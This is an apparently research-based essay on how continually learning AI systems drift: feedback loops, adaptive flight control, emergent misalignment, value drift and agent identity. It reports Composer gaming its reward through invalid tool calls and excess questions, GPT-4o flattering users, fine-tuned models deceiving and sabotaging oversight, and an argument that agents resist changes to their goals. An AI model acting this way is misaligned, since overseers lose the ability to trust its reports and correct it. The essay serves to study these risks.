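During compound drift, an agent whose weights never changed went from asking for missing details in about one test in twenty to three in five, then back to one in twelve, all within 100 training tasks. Its learning rate was zero, but its behaviour changed quickly, including on some tasks that the new experience was not about. This supports the first premise of the argument about fast learning and shows that the premise does not depend on weight updates. However, these tests measured skill at narrow tasks with one fairly small model, and they leave open whether memory can change an agent's aims.

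A promise to keep a model's weights fixed therefore covers only part of the system that people use. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, treat reliability as a property of the whole harness over its lifetime. They followed agents with 10 memory systems through 50 to 200 sessions and found that accuracy generally declined. Fluent replies could hide that a needed detail was no longer in memory. In some systems, replacing the model that maintained the memory made the agent lose facts it had kept before.

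Because the weights are frozen, the developer can return the agent to its original behaviour by restoring the original harness, apart from random variation and changes in the agent's surroundings. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the rest is harder. In a store like ReasoningBank's, the developer can delete a single entry, but in a prompt that GEPA has condensed several times, the same sentence may contain both the mistake and something useful.

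## Learning from data that the system's own behaviour produces

A deployed system that keeps learning helps to produce its own training data, because it trains on people's responses to its actions. A small change in its behaviour can therefore alter the data in a way that causes a further change. Most fine-tuning experiments don't have this feedback, because researchers choose the training data in advance.

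In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. That model need not be the best one. For example, the bank's forecast may be accurate even though the applicant would have repaid at a lower rate.

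### A simple model of the feedback loop

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Suppose predictions match actual viewing until the prediction for one video happens to rise by a minute. If the better placement adds s minutes of viewing, the training target has shifted s times as much as the prediction did.

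Let d be the prediction's deviation from its original value. Each update closes a fraction a of the gap between prediction and target, as in the running estimate of delivery times. The gap is sd − d, so

new deviation = d + a(sd − d) = (1 + a(s − 1)) × d

If s is 0.5, the deviation shrinks. It halves in about 13 or 14 updates at a = 0.1 and in two or three at a = 0.5. If s is 1.5, it grows:

| Fraction a | Each update multiplies the deviation by | Updates needed to double it | Time at one update every five hours | Time at one update a month |
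|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | about 14 | about 3 days | about 14 months |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | about 3 | about 16 hours | about 3 months |

In these cases, whether the deviation grows depends on s. The size and frequency of updates determine how long people have to notice the deviation. It can't grow forever, because viewers have limited time, so s must eventually fall. The model also assumes that people respond before the next update. If they take a month to change their habits, retraining every five hours speeds up the loop by less than the table shows.

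Learning speed matters more when a prediction is self-defeating, because slower learning can then prevent instability altogether. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road and sends many drivers down it, the road fills up, so s is negative. With s = −1.5, an update at a = 0.5 multiplies the deviation by −0.25, and the forecasts soon settle. At a = 1, which means retraining fully on the latest data, the factor is −1.5, and the forecasts swing back and forth more and more widely.

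A loop that settles can still magnify an outside influence. If s is 0.8 and a new fashion permanently adds one minute to the target, the prediction eventually rises by 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five minutes. The value of a affects how long the rise takes but not its final size.

Hardt shows that a developer can control strong positive feedback by penalising large predictions during training. With full retraining, a penalty of strength δ changes the factor from s to s / (1 + δ). If s is 1.5 and δ is 1, the factor is 0.75, so the deviation shrinks. The penalty changes the size of the predictions, but they end up proportional to the videos' underlying quality if feedback is equally strong for every video. They may not be if its strength varies.

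A developer can also estimate s from two successive updates. If, at a = 0.1, the prediction changes by 1.00 minute and then by 1.05 minutes, the ratio of 1.05 implies that s is 1.5. Hardt warns that this calculation fails if the surroundings are changing for other reasons, as they usually are for a deployed system.

### Adaptive flight control

Aircraft engineers met these problems decades before AI developers did. A flight controller measures an error, such as a nose that is rising too quickly, and moves the control surfaces to correct it. Its gain is how strongly it responds to an error of a given size. If the gain is too low, the aircraft is sluggish, and if it is too high, the controller overcorrects in one direction and then the other, so the aircraft oscillates. The best gain varies during a flight because a control surface has much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so an adaptive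 controller adjusts its own gains.

One of the first aircraft to use such a controller was the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes the MH-96, the controller on the third X-15. The MH-96 monitored its own output for oscillations at about half a cycle per second, where engineers expected instability to appear. It lowered the gains if these oscillations exceeded a set level and raised them otherwise, which kept the gains as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with ordinary controllers, especially during re-entry.

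On November 15, 1967, the third X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to a NASA review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), it is the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to electrical arcing in an experiment on board. The electrical disturbance began a minute after launch, lasted almost three minutes and left Adams without reliable control. The aircraft entered a spin and came out of it in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96, its adaptive control system, began swinging the control surfaces to their limits and back as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft started to break up under the loads from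 these oscillations.

Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gains were at or near their maximum. Barshi and colleagues also blame people and procedures. Adams could very likely have recovered the aircraft if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. The accident is therefore good evidence against running a self-adjusting system close to the edge of stability, but weaker evidence against fast adaptation, since the aircraft was already out of control when the oscillations began.

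Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found a more general weakness. The adaptive controllers they studied changed each gain according to a rule of this form:

rate of change of the gain = adaptation speed × error × signal that the gain multiplies

Other researchers had proved that such controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer's model of the machine had the right basic structure. Real machines also have fast vibrations and small delays that the model leaves out. When Rohrs and colleagues included some of these in a simulation, an oscillating command could make the system unstable. At one frequency, the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so each correction added to the error it was meant to remove. The system remained stable when the command oscillated at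 about half that frequency.

A small, persistent disturbance caused a less visible failure, because it left an error that never disappeared and kept the gains drifting. In one simulation, the machine's output seemed to settle while a gain drifted steadily, until the whole system became unstable. Weaker disturbances only postponed the failure. Halving the part of the disturbance that reached the output quadrupled the time to failure. The rule for changing the gains suggests that faster adaptation would make the failure happen sooner, but slow adaptation alone would not remove the cause.

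Engineers later looked for ways to adapt quickly without this drift. In a commentary published with Rohrs and colleagues' paper, Karl Johan Åström suggested adding test signals, or switching adaptation off, when the incoming data contains too little information. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues keep the adjustable values inside a fixed boundary and prove that this protects certain systems against dynamics missing from the model. In L1 adaptive control, the controller estimates changes in the aircraft very quickly, but a filter removes the fastest variations from its commands before they reach the control surfaces.

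Dydek and colleagues tested a modern controller on a simulated X-15. It added adaptive corrections to a fixed baseline controller and did not adapt to errors that arose only because a control surface had reached its limit. When they cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%, the simulated MH-96 lost control, while the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Guarantees for such a controller depend on a mathematical description of the aircraft and its limits, and nobody has a comparable description of how millions of users will respond to a change in a chatbot.

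### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor's coding model Composer learns in a loop of this kind. Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and converts users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all the weights, tests the new checkpoint for significant losses of ability, and deploys it if the results are good. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

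Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If a success scores +1 and a failure −1, an honest attempt at a task that Composer completes 20% of the time scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 it gets from an invalid call. On a task with a 90% success rate, an honest attempt averages +0.8, so an invalid call offers no advantage. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

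The second way was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually discourage Composer from asking more. Jackson and colleagues write that, without intervention, Composer would have made edits far less often. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

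In both cases, Composer's behaviour changed the data it was trained on. Broken calls kept likely failures out of the data, and asking questions gave users no code to reject. The reward could therefore improve while the model became less useful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also earn approval by telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about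 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

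Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in ratings can have this effect. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its answers. If those answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and the others receive 0.5, training initially makes agreement more common. This can happen even if many users prefer a correction, because only the averages matter. In their experiments, such gaps in reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

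OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the new model, but their approval was the same kind of evidence that the new reward used, so it was a poor check on that reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results.

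OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since releasing the model in May 2024, so very frequent updating wasn't the cause. One large update was enough to cause the problem, and the company withdrew it within days, before the model could go through many rounds of training on reactions to its own flattery. The episode shows that user feedback can push a model in an unwanted direction, but it doesn't show whether the change would have kept growing.

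### How much Tay learned from its users

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Many of the worst messages came from a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay copy whatever a user wrote, and copying does not require any lasting change in the system. Learning therefore explains less of Tay's failure than people often assume when they cite it as a system that quickly learned bad behaviour.

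According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, Tay also absorbed some of the abusive language and used it without prompting, as in an answer that linked the comedian Ricky Gervais's atheism to Hitler. That answer shows that Tay could produce offensive text on its own, but the text could have come from the original training data rather than that day's conversations. Tay is clear evidence that hostile users can exploit a public chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence about fast learning.

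### Whether frequent updates make correction easier

Developers who update often can also correct mistakes often. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose reward gaming that a simulated test would miss, and that each attempt to game the reward "essentially becomes a bug report". Cursor's experience with Composer supports their argument, because Cursor found both problems and changed its training. A developer who releases one version a year might leave a similar fault uncorrected for months.

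Faster updates shorten the time between finding a fault and releasing a fix, but not the time it takes someone to notice the fault. In the simple model with s = 1.5 and an update every five hours, a deviation grows by about 26% between daily checks at a = 0.1, but almost triples at a = 0.5. With weekly checks, it grows about fivefold even at a = 0.1. Frequent correction therefore works only if checks are frequent enough for the speed of learning and measure the behaviour that is changing.

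They may also have to rely on something other than users' complaints. A programmer soon notices when an assistant stops editing code, but someone who enjoys flattery may never report it. Jackson and colleagues say that improving the reward leads to a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition failed in both of Composer's cases, and it could also fail, with few complaints, in a system that optimises approval.

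Another advantage of rapid updating is that the training data stays on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. On-policy data can also reduce forgetting. But because it comes from the system's current behaviour, it carries any new fault straight into the next update. Tests between updates provide some outside evidence, although Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a system may adapt to tests that developers run repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into its training.

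## Value drift

Value drift is a change over time, unintended by a system's developers, in what the system aims at or how it ranks its aims. An aim, or goal, is what a system's choices tend to favour, and it requires no feelings or wishes. Composer's invalid tool calls and GPT-4o's flattery were changes in behaviour. It is harder to tell whether either system's aims also changed, and the second premise of the argument about fast learning depends on questions like this.

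### How value drift differs from other changes

Suppose a bank's assistant used to warn customers about the risks of a loan and has stopped doing so. Several different things could have happened:

- The assistant has forgotten. It can't name the risks even when someone asks for them directly.
- Its goal was wrong from the start. It only ever aimed to satisfy whoever was checking, and it stopped when the checks stopped. An earlier checkpoint would do the same in the same situation.
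- One of its beliefs has changed. It now believes that customers see the warnings on another page, and it starts warning them again once someone corrects the mistake.
- Its values have drifted. It can name the risks and knows that customers won't see them elsewhere, but it now favours sales over informing people. An earlier checkpoint in the same situation did not.

A goal that was wrong all along can look like drift if no one measured it at the start. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave language models about 1,200 personas based on real people's answers to an international survey of values, then had them discuss topics such as remote work and the retirement age. More than half of the personas failed from the outset to express their assigned values. Only 2% to 7% drifted over repeated conversations.

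A change of belief can alter behaviour as much as a change of aims. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, contrasts a belief about which folder a report belongs in with the belief that AI agents are a type of person. An assistant that aims not to harm people might start protecting other programs from deletion if it came to believe that they were people too. Its aim would be unchanged but would apply to more things. The distinction matters for repair because a developer can correct a false belief with evidence, whereas a changed aim may need retraining.

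When a model stops refusing dangerous requests, the change is difficult to classify. If the model no longer recognises the requests as dangerous, it has lost an ability. If it still calls them dangerous when asked but helps anyway, it has changed how it ranks its aims. Most experiments count only refusals, so their results don't distinguish between these cases.

The definition of value drift is harder to apply to an assistant that grows blunter with one user who prefers bluntness. If the assistant aims to speak to each person in the way that person finds useful, it has learned a fact about the user and its aims are unchanged. Its developers probably also intended it to adapt. Its values have drifted if it becomes blunt with everyone, or stays blunt when the same user writes about a death in the family and asks for gentleness, because it is then favouring bluntness over the preferences that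 bluntness was supposed to serve.

Real agents do apply preferences where they don't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as thrift or impatience in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks where those preferences did not apply. The preferences made the agents choose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. If reminding an agent where a preference applies restores the old settings, the agent had only misunderstood the user. But instructions in the prompt did not fully solve the problem, so some of these cases are borderline value drift.

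### Training pressure during deployment

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, proposes that an agent's goals could change after release through training pressure in deployment, reflection on its own values, or the spread of values through shared memory.

Before release, developers can choose training data that is unlikely to teach bad values, but during deployment, training favours whatever does well at the agent's job. The post compares this to people paid by the hour who become less honest about how they spend their time. Cursor's reward had a similar effect on Composer, but only within coding. For values to drift more widely, lessons from one kind of work would have to affect unrelated choices.

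Emergent misalignment is an example of value drift. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an insecure answer. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, so the effect can occur without bad examples to copy.

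Value drift from narrow fine-tuning can spread to other fields without making most answers misaligned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts from outside those fields, respectively.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity, using a tool that separates it into millions of features. They found a feature, which they named "toxic persona", that was most active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Fine-tuning may therefore have activated a character that the model had already learned from its original training text, which would explain how narrow training could affect the model's behavior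 so broadly.

It would also explain why the damage was easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Rewarding models for gaming real coding tasks, which is closer to what happened to Composer, did not cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and attempts to sabotage oversight.

It is less clear how often ordinary human writing has this effect. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum and found that even the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. One of the main scores in Zhang's study also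 falls when answers become less coherent, which could explain part of the disagreement.

Training data can also teach values without anyone having chosen them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They defined two measures:

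drift magnitude = average probability of a stance at the end − average probability at the start

drift time = training steps needed to come close to the stance's highest or lowest level / total training steps

Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not views on immigration.

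Later training on standard collections of preferred and rejected answers usually changed these stances less, because the two answers in each pair tended to express the same values. One method still raised support on climate change by 0.27. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that consistently favoured one side, a common method raised support on immigration by 0.53. A model's stances might therefore change a lot if users consistently reward one opinion, but only a little if they rate answers for style. The first stage of these experiments started from models that were not yet assistants, so it is better evidence of how values form than of how a finished product's values drift.

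### Agents that lose safety behaviour through their own experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from their own work without any deliberately harmful data. A coding agent went through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, although its weights had not changed. In another experiment, two models trained for 200 steps on coding problems they set themselves, and tests every ten steps showed a gradual decline in safety.

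A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then concluded that refunds bring high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. This may be a change in belief rather than value drift. If the agent had aimed at high ratings all along, its goal was wrong from the start, and the refund only changed its belief about how to reach that goal.

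Shao and colleagues also tested seven leading models on 40 cases with hand-written records of past successes and failures. The models never acted unsafely without these records, but several did so in more than 60% of cases with them. Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below its original level. The problem was therefore partly that the agents relied too heavily on their memories, which is easier to fix than a change in the underlying model.

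Shao and colleagues also used software to improve how an agent combined its attempts at coding tasks. The improved procedure made three attempts and tended to pick the most detailed one, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The change had unintentionally made the system as a whole favour detail over caution.

### Reflection that reorganises values

An agent could also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it value systematization when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is a person with ordinary moral intuitions who becomes a utilitarian and then cares mainly about maximising welfare.

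Suppose an assistant follows three rules: keep clients' data confidential, admit mistakes, and don't contact people at night. It might summarise them as "protect people's interests", which fits each rule and also applies to new situations. But the summary would let the assistant reveal a client's data whenever it judged that doing so served people better, which the original rule forbade.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests several things that could prompt an agent to reflect on its values. The agent may find that being helpful conflicts with being harmless. It may encounter a situation where people have no settled preferences, or change its mind about a basic concept such as consciousness. Developers may also ask it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its core values after careful thought.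 An agent with lasting memory can keep the conclusions it reaches.

One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post argues that planning already requires an agent to question its subgoals, and that this habit may extend to its higher aims, but acknowledges that several other researchers disagree.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) made this concern testable in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. An agent on a long task must sometimes abandon a plan that isn't working. Ideally, it should reconsider a step whenever planning again from that step, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that applied this rule without limit would reconsider its highest aims as well as its tactics, and drop any aim that did not survive scrutiny.

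In one test, models started solving quadratic equations by factoring, which could not work for these equations, and the researchers recorded when the models switched to the quadratic formula. A separate test measured how stable the models' preferences were. More capable models came closer to the ideal rule, but their preferences were also less stable. The preference test compared only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Giving up a method for solving an equation is also very different from giving up honesty, so the case for this route still rests mainly on argument.

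### Spread through shared memory

Values could also pass from one copy of an agent to another, though at present this mostly requires human help. The LessWrong post cites a report by Adele Lopez on chatbot personas that persuade users to publish prompts, which other people then use to recreate the same persona. Copies that share a memory or receive the same weight updates would not need human help. An early example is several copies of the coding agent Claude Code reading one shared instruction file.

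Shared memory makes rare events matter more. If one session in 10,000 produces a bad conclusion, it affects only one copy when each copy has its own memory, but every later session may read it if the agent writes it into a shared memory. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that some values are especially likely to spread this way. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later copies, while an agent that only prefers short sentences does not.

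Atif and colleagues had agents argue with people of different views, simulated by the same models, and store a summary of each discussion along with its likely effect on their values. Few of the agents changed much, which is some evidence that drift does not spread easily. But each agent had its own memory, so the experiment tested resistance to persuasion, not what happens when one agent can write directly into another's notes.

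### Whether faster updates cause more drift

Few of these experiments varied the speed of learning. The clearest exception is *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests after training on most of the tasks. The models also generally learned the tasks better at that rate, so the extra damage may have come from learning more rather than faster. This would fit the chemistry-forum researchers' finding that the learning-rate schedules they compared made little difference to misbehaviour at similar levels of training loss.

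Bhatia and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty that keeps a model close to its reference model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed more drift. Their main experiments did not vary the learning rate. Shao and colleagues followed safety over time but did not compare fast and slow versions of the same agent. None of these studies varied how often a changed system was deployed. There is good evidence that learning can change how a system ranks its aims, but much less evidence that faster learning changes that ranking more.

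### Why an agent might protect its goals

So far, the agent has been something that training acts on. A sufficiently capable agent might instead resist changes to its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any such agent would have a reason to do so. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The agent chooses actions by predicting their results and judging those results by its current goals.
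2. What it does in future will depend on the goals it has then.
3. A future self with the same goals will usually do more to achieve them than one with different goals.
4. Changing its goals would therefore usually lead to worse results, as judged by its current goals.
5. If the agent can foresee this and can choose whether to change, it will usually choose not to.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved when this argument holds. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score between 0 and 1) or its next policy (its rule for choosing actions). Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, for every step into the future. The agent that preserves its goals calculates

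value of an action = expected (score of the result + γ × value of what its next version will do)

and uses its *current* utility function for both terms.

Suppose a chess agent scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so an agent that wins half its games expects a total of 5. The agent then discovers a command that would make its utility function score every outcome 1. If it used the command, it would stop caring about chess and win only a tenth of its games. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways an agent could evaluate this choice.

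| How the agent evaluates the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the scores its future self will give | 5 | 10 | Changes |
| By its current goal, but assuming that it will go on playing as before | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| By its current goal, with a correct prediction of how it will play | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Only the last agent can safely modify itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also be the best for its original goal. It may still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster, but not in a way that makes it serve that goal less well.

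The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. It does not cover changes that other people make to the agent, and the chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports who won. More importantly for continual learning, Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a learning algorithm that adjusts its choices as data arrives is still following one fixed policy. A developer's training program updates a deployed model's weights without the model's approval, so the model could influence the result only indirectly, for example through the behaviour that becomes its training data.

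### Gandhi and the murder pill

Even an agent that approves each change to its values can end up with values it would have rejected at the start. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and knows that the pill would lead him to kill. But he might take a pill that makes him only 1% more willing to kill in return for a large gift to the poor, since he would still be almost certain never to kill anyone. If he then receives the same offer again and keeps accepting, he could eventually become willing to kill.

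Suppose Gandhi's commitment to non-violence starts at 100, and each pill lowers it by 1 and brings 2 units of good. He counts the harm of a change as the square of the distance it moves him from his current values. The first pill does 1 unit of harm and 2 of good, so he takes it. He judges the second pill from a commitment of 99, and it seems to do the same harm and good as the first. After 100 pills he has gained 200 units of good and has no commitment left. The original Gandhi would have put the harm of the whole series at 100², or 10,000, and refused.

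Gandhi would refuse the first pill if he foresaw the whole series, unless he could be sure of stopping in time. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' proof must therefore predict what its changed self will choose, not only how much the next step will change it.

A developer can make the same mistake by comparing each new checkpoint only with the one before it. If every update changed the system as much as one pill changes Gandhi, a commitment could be gone after 100 updates, which would take about three weeks at Composer's fastest pace.

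### When a change in values is an improvement

An agent that never changed its values would keep any mistaken ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent in their proof would resist correction if developers had specified its original goal incorrectly. People often regard some changes in their own values as progress, such as coming to care about animal suffering. The LessWrong post acknowledges that reorganising values can be desirable and even necessary, but says the same process could lead an agent to conclude that it should kill everyone to end suffering.

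The definition of value drift excludes changes that developers intend, but intended changes can be harmful and unintended ones can turn out well. Distinguishing improvement from mere drift therefore requires a separate criterion.

One possible test is to restore the original checkpoint, give it the facts and arguments the agent has encountered since, and ask whether it approves of the whole change. This avoids Gandhi's mistake of judging each small change separately. But the original checkpoint may have had bad values, or may accept any argument.

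Developers can also test what caused a value to change. Suppose an assistant has become more willing to support impulsive decisions after months of user ratings. A developer could train a copy on the same conversations with the ratings reversed. If the copy becomes less willing just as easily, the original change followed the ratings and gives no reason to think the new value is better. A change that came from noticing a real conflict between two rules should depend less on which answers users approved.

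Neither test can replace a human decision. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to report any disagreement that remains after genuine reflection, which lets the company examine a proposed change before it takes effect. If the company then adopts the new value, the change is no longer value drift, though it may still be a mistake.

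## What makes a changed agent a different agent

The third premise of the argument about fast learning is that a system whose goals and commitments change enough becomes a different agent for those who rely on it. Whether this is true depends on what "different" means. Evidence that values can drift does not establish it, because people also change their values and remain the same people.

### Being the same thing and being similar

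Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is exact likeness, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two new phones of the same model are exactly alike, but they are two phones. A phone with a cracked screen is still the phone its owner bought, though it no longer looks the same. Numerical identity is all or nothing, and if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Similarity has degrees and doesn't carry over like this. In a row of a hundred paint samples, each may look like its neighbour although the first is white and the last is black.

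A bank that relies on its assistant to warn customers about loans needs those warnings to continue. If they stop, it doesn't help the bank that the assistant is numerically the same one, whereas a perfect copy would keep giving them. The premise therefore only requires the agent to become less similar to its earlier self in the respects that people rely on, even if no new agent has taken its place.

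Numerical identity matters more for responsibility. If an assistant promises a refund in March and its successor denies the claim in June, the customer wants to know who must honor the promise. For current products, that is usually the company, however much its assistant has changed.

### Connectedness, continuity and Methuselah

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological links, not numerical identity. Parfit distinguished two relations:

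- Psychological connectedness is the holding of direct links. A person remembers yesterday's conversation, carries out an intention formed last week, or still has a trait from childhood. Connectedness has degrees, because there can be more or fewer links.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit called connectedness strong if the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people.

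A woman of 80 may have few direct links to herself at 8. She is still psychologically continuous with that child, because on every day in between she was strongly connected to herself the day before.

According to *Reasons for Persons*, a LessWrong essay, Parfit's view implies that as long as the continuity exists, it shouldn't matter whether we call the later person "me" or "my clone". The essay mostly agrees, but notes that Parfit's view also implies that most people are very wrong about something very familiar to them.

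In the 1976 paper *Survival and Identity*, the philosopher David Lewis described a life that has continuity throughout but no connectedness between its distant parts. His example is the biblical Methuselah, who lives for 969 years while new memories crowd out old ones. At 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and his character at 90 has almost vanished by the time he is 220. Lewis supposed for the sake of argument that connectedness runs out after 137 years. If a person is a stretch of life whose parts are all connected with one another, Methuselah's life then contains many overlapping persons, each lasting 137 years.

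### How update frequency affects connectedness

A system that keeps learning could go through Methuselah's changes much faster. Suppose that each update keeps 99% of the links that remain between the current agent and the original one. After n updates, the share left is

share of original links = 0.99ⁿ

This falls to about half after 69 updates. Those updates take about two weeks at Composer's fastest pace of one every five hours, and nearly six years at one a month.

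| Time since the start | Links left, one update every five hours | Links left, one update a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 100% |
| 30 days | 24% | 99% |
| 1 year | almost none | 89% |
| 10 years | almost none | 30% |

Parfit's threshold refers to human lives, so an AI agent needs a different standard. If the standard is the number of links an unchanged agent would have from one day to the next, both agents in the table are continuous, because even the fast one keeps 95% of its links each day, far more than the half that Parfit's threshold requires. Both eventually lose their connectedness to the original agent, the fast one within months.

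The 99% figure is an illustration, because nobody has measured it for a real system. The calculation also depends on several assumptions, mainly that losses are independent, so that every remaining link is equally likely to disappear at each update. Suppose instead that half the links are in parts that learning doesn't change, such as fixed instructions, and that each update removes 2% of the remaining links elsewhere. After the first update, 99% of all the links would still remain. After 69 updates, 62% would remain, and the share would never fall below half. Links would disappear faster than in the table if each update removed 1% of the original number, as Gandhi's pills did with his commitment to non-violence.

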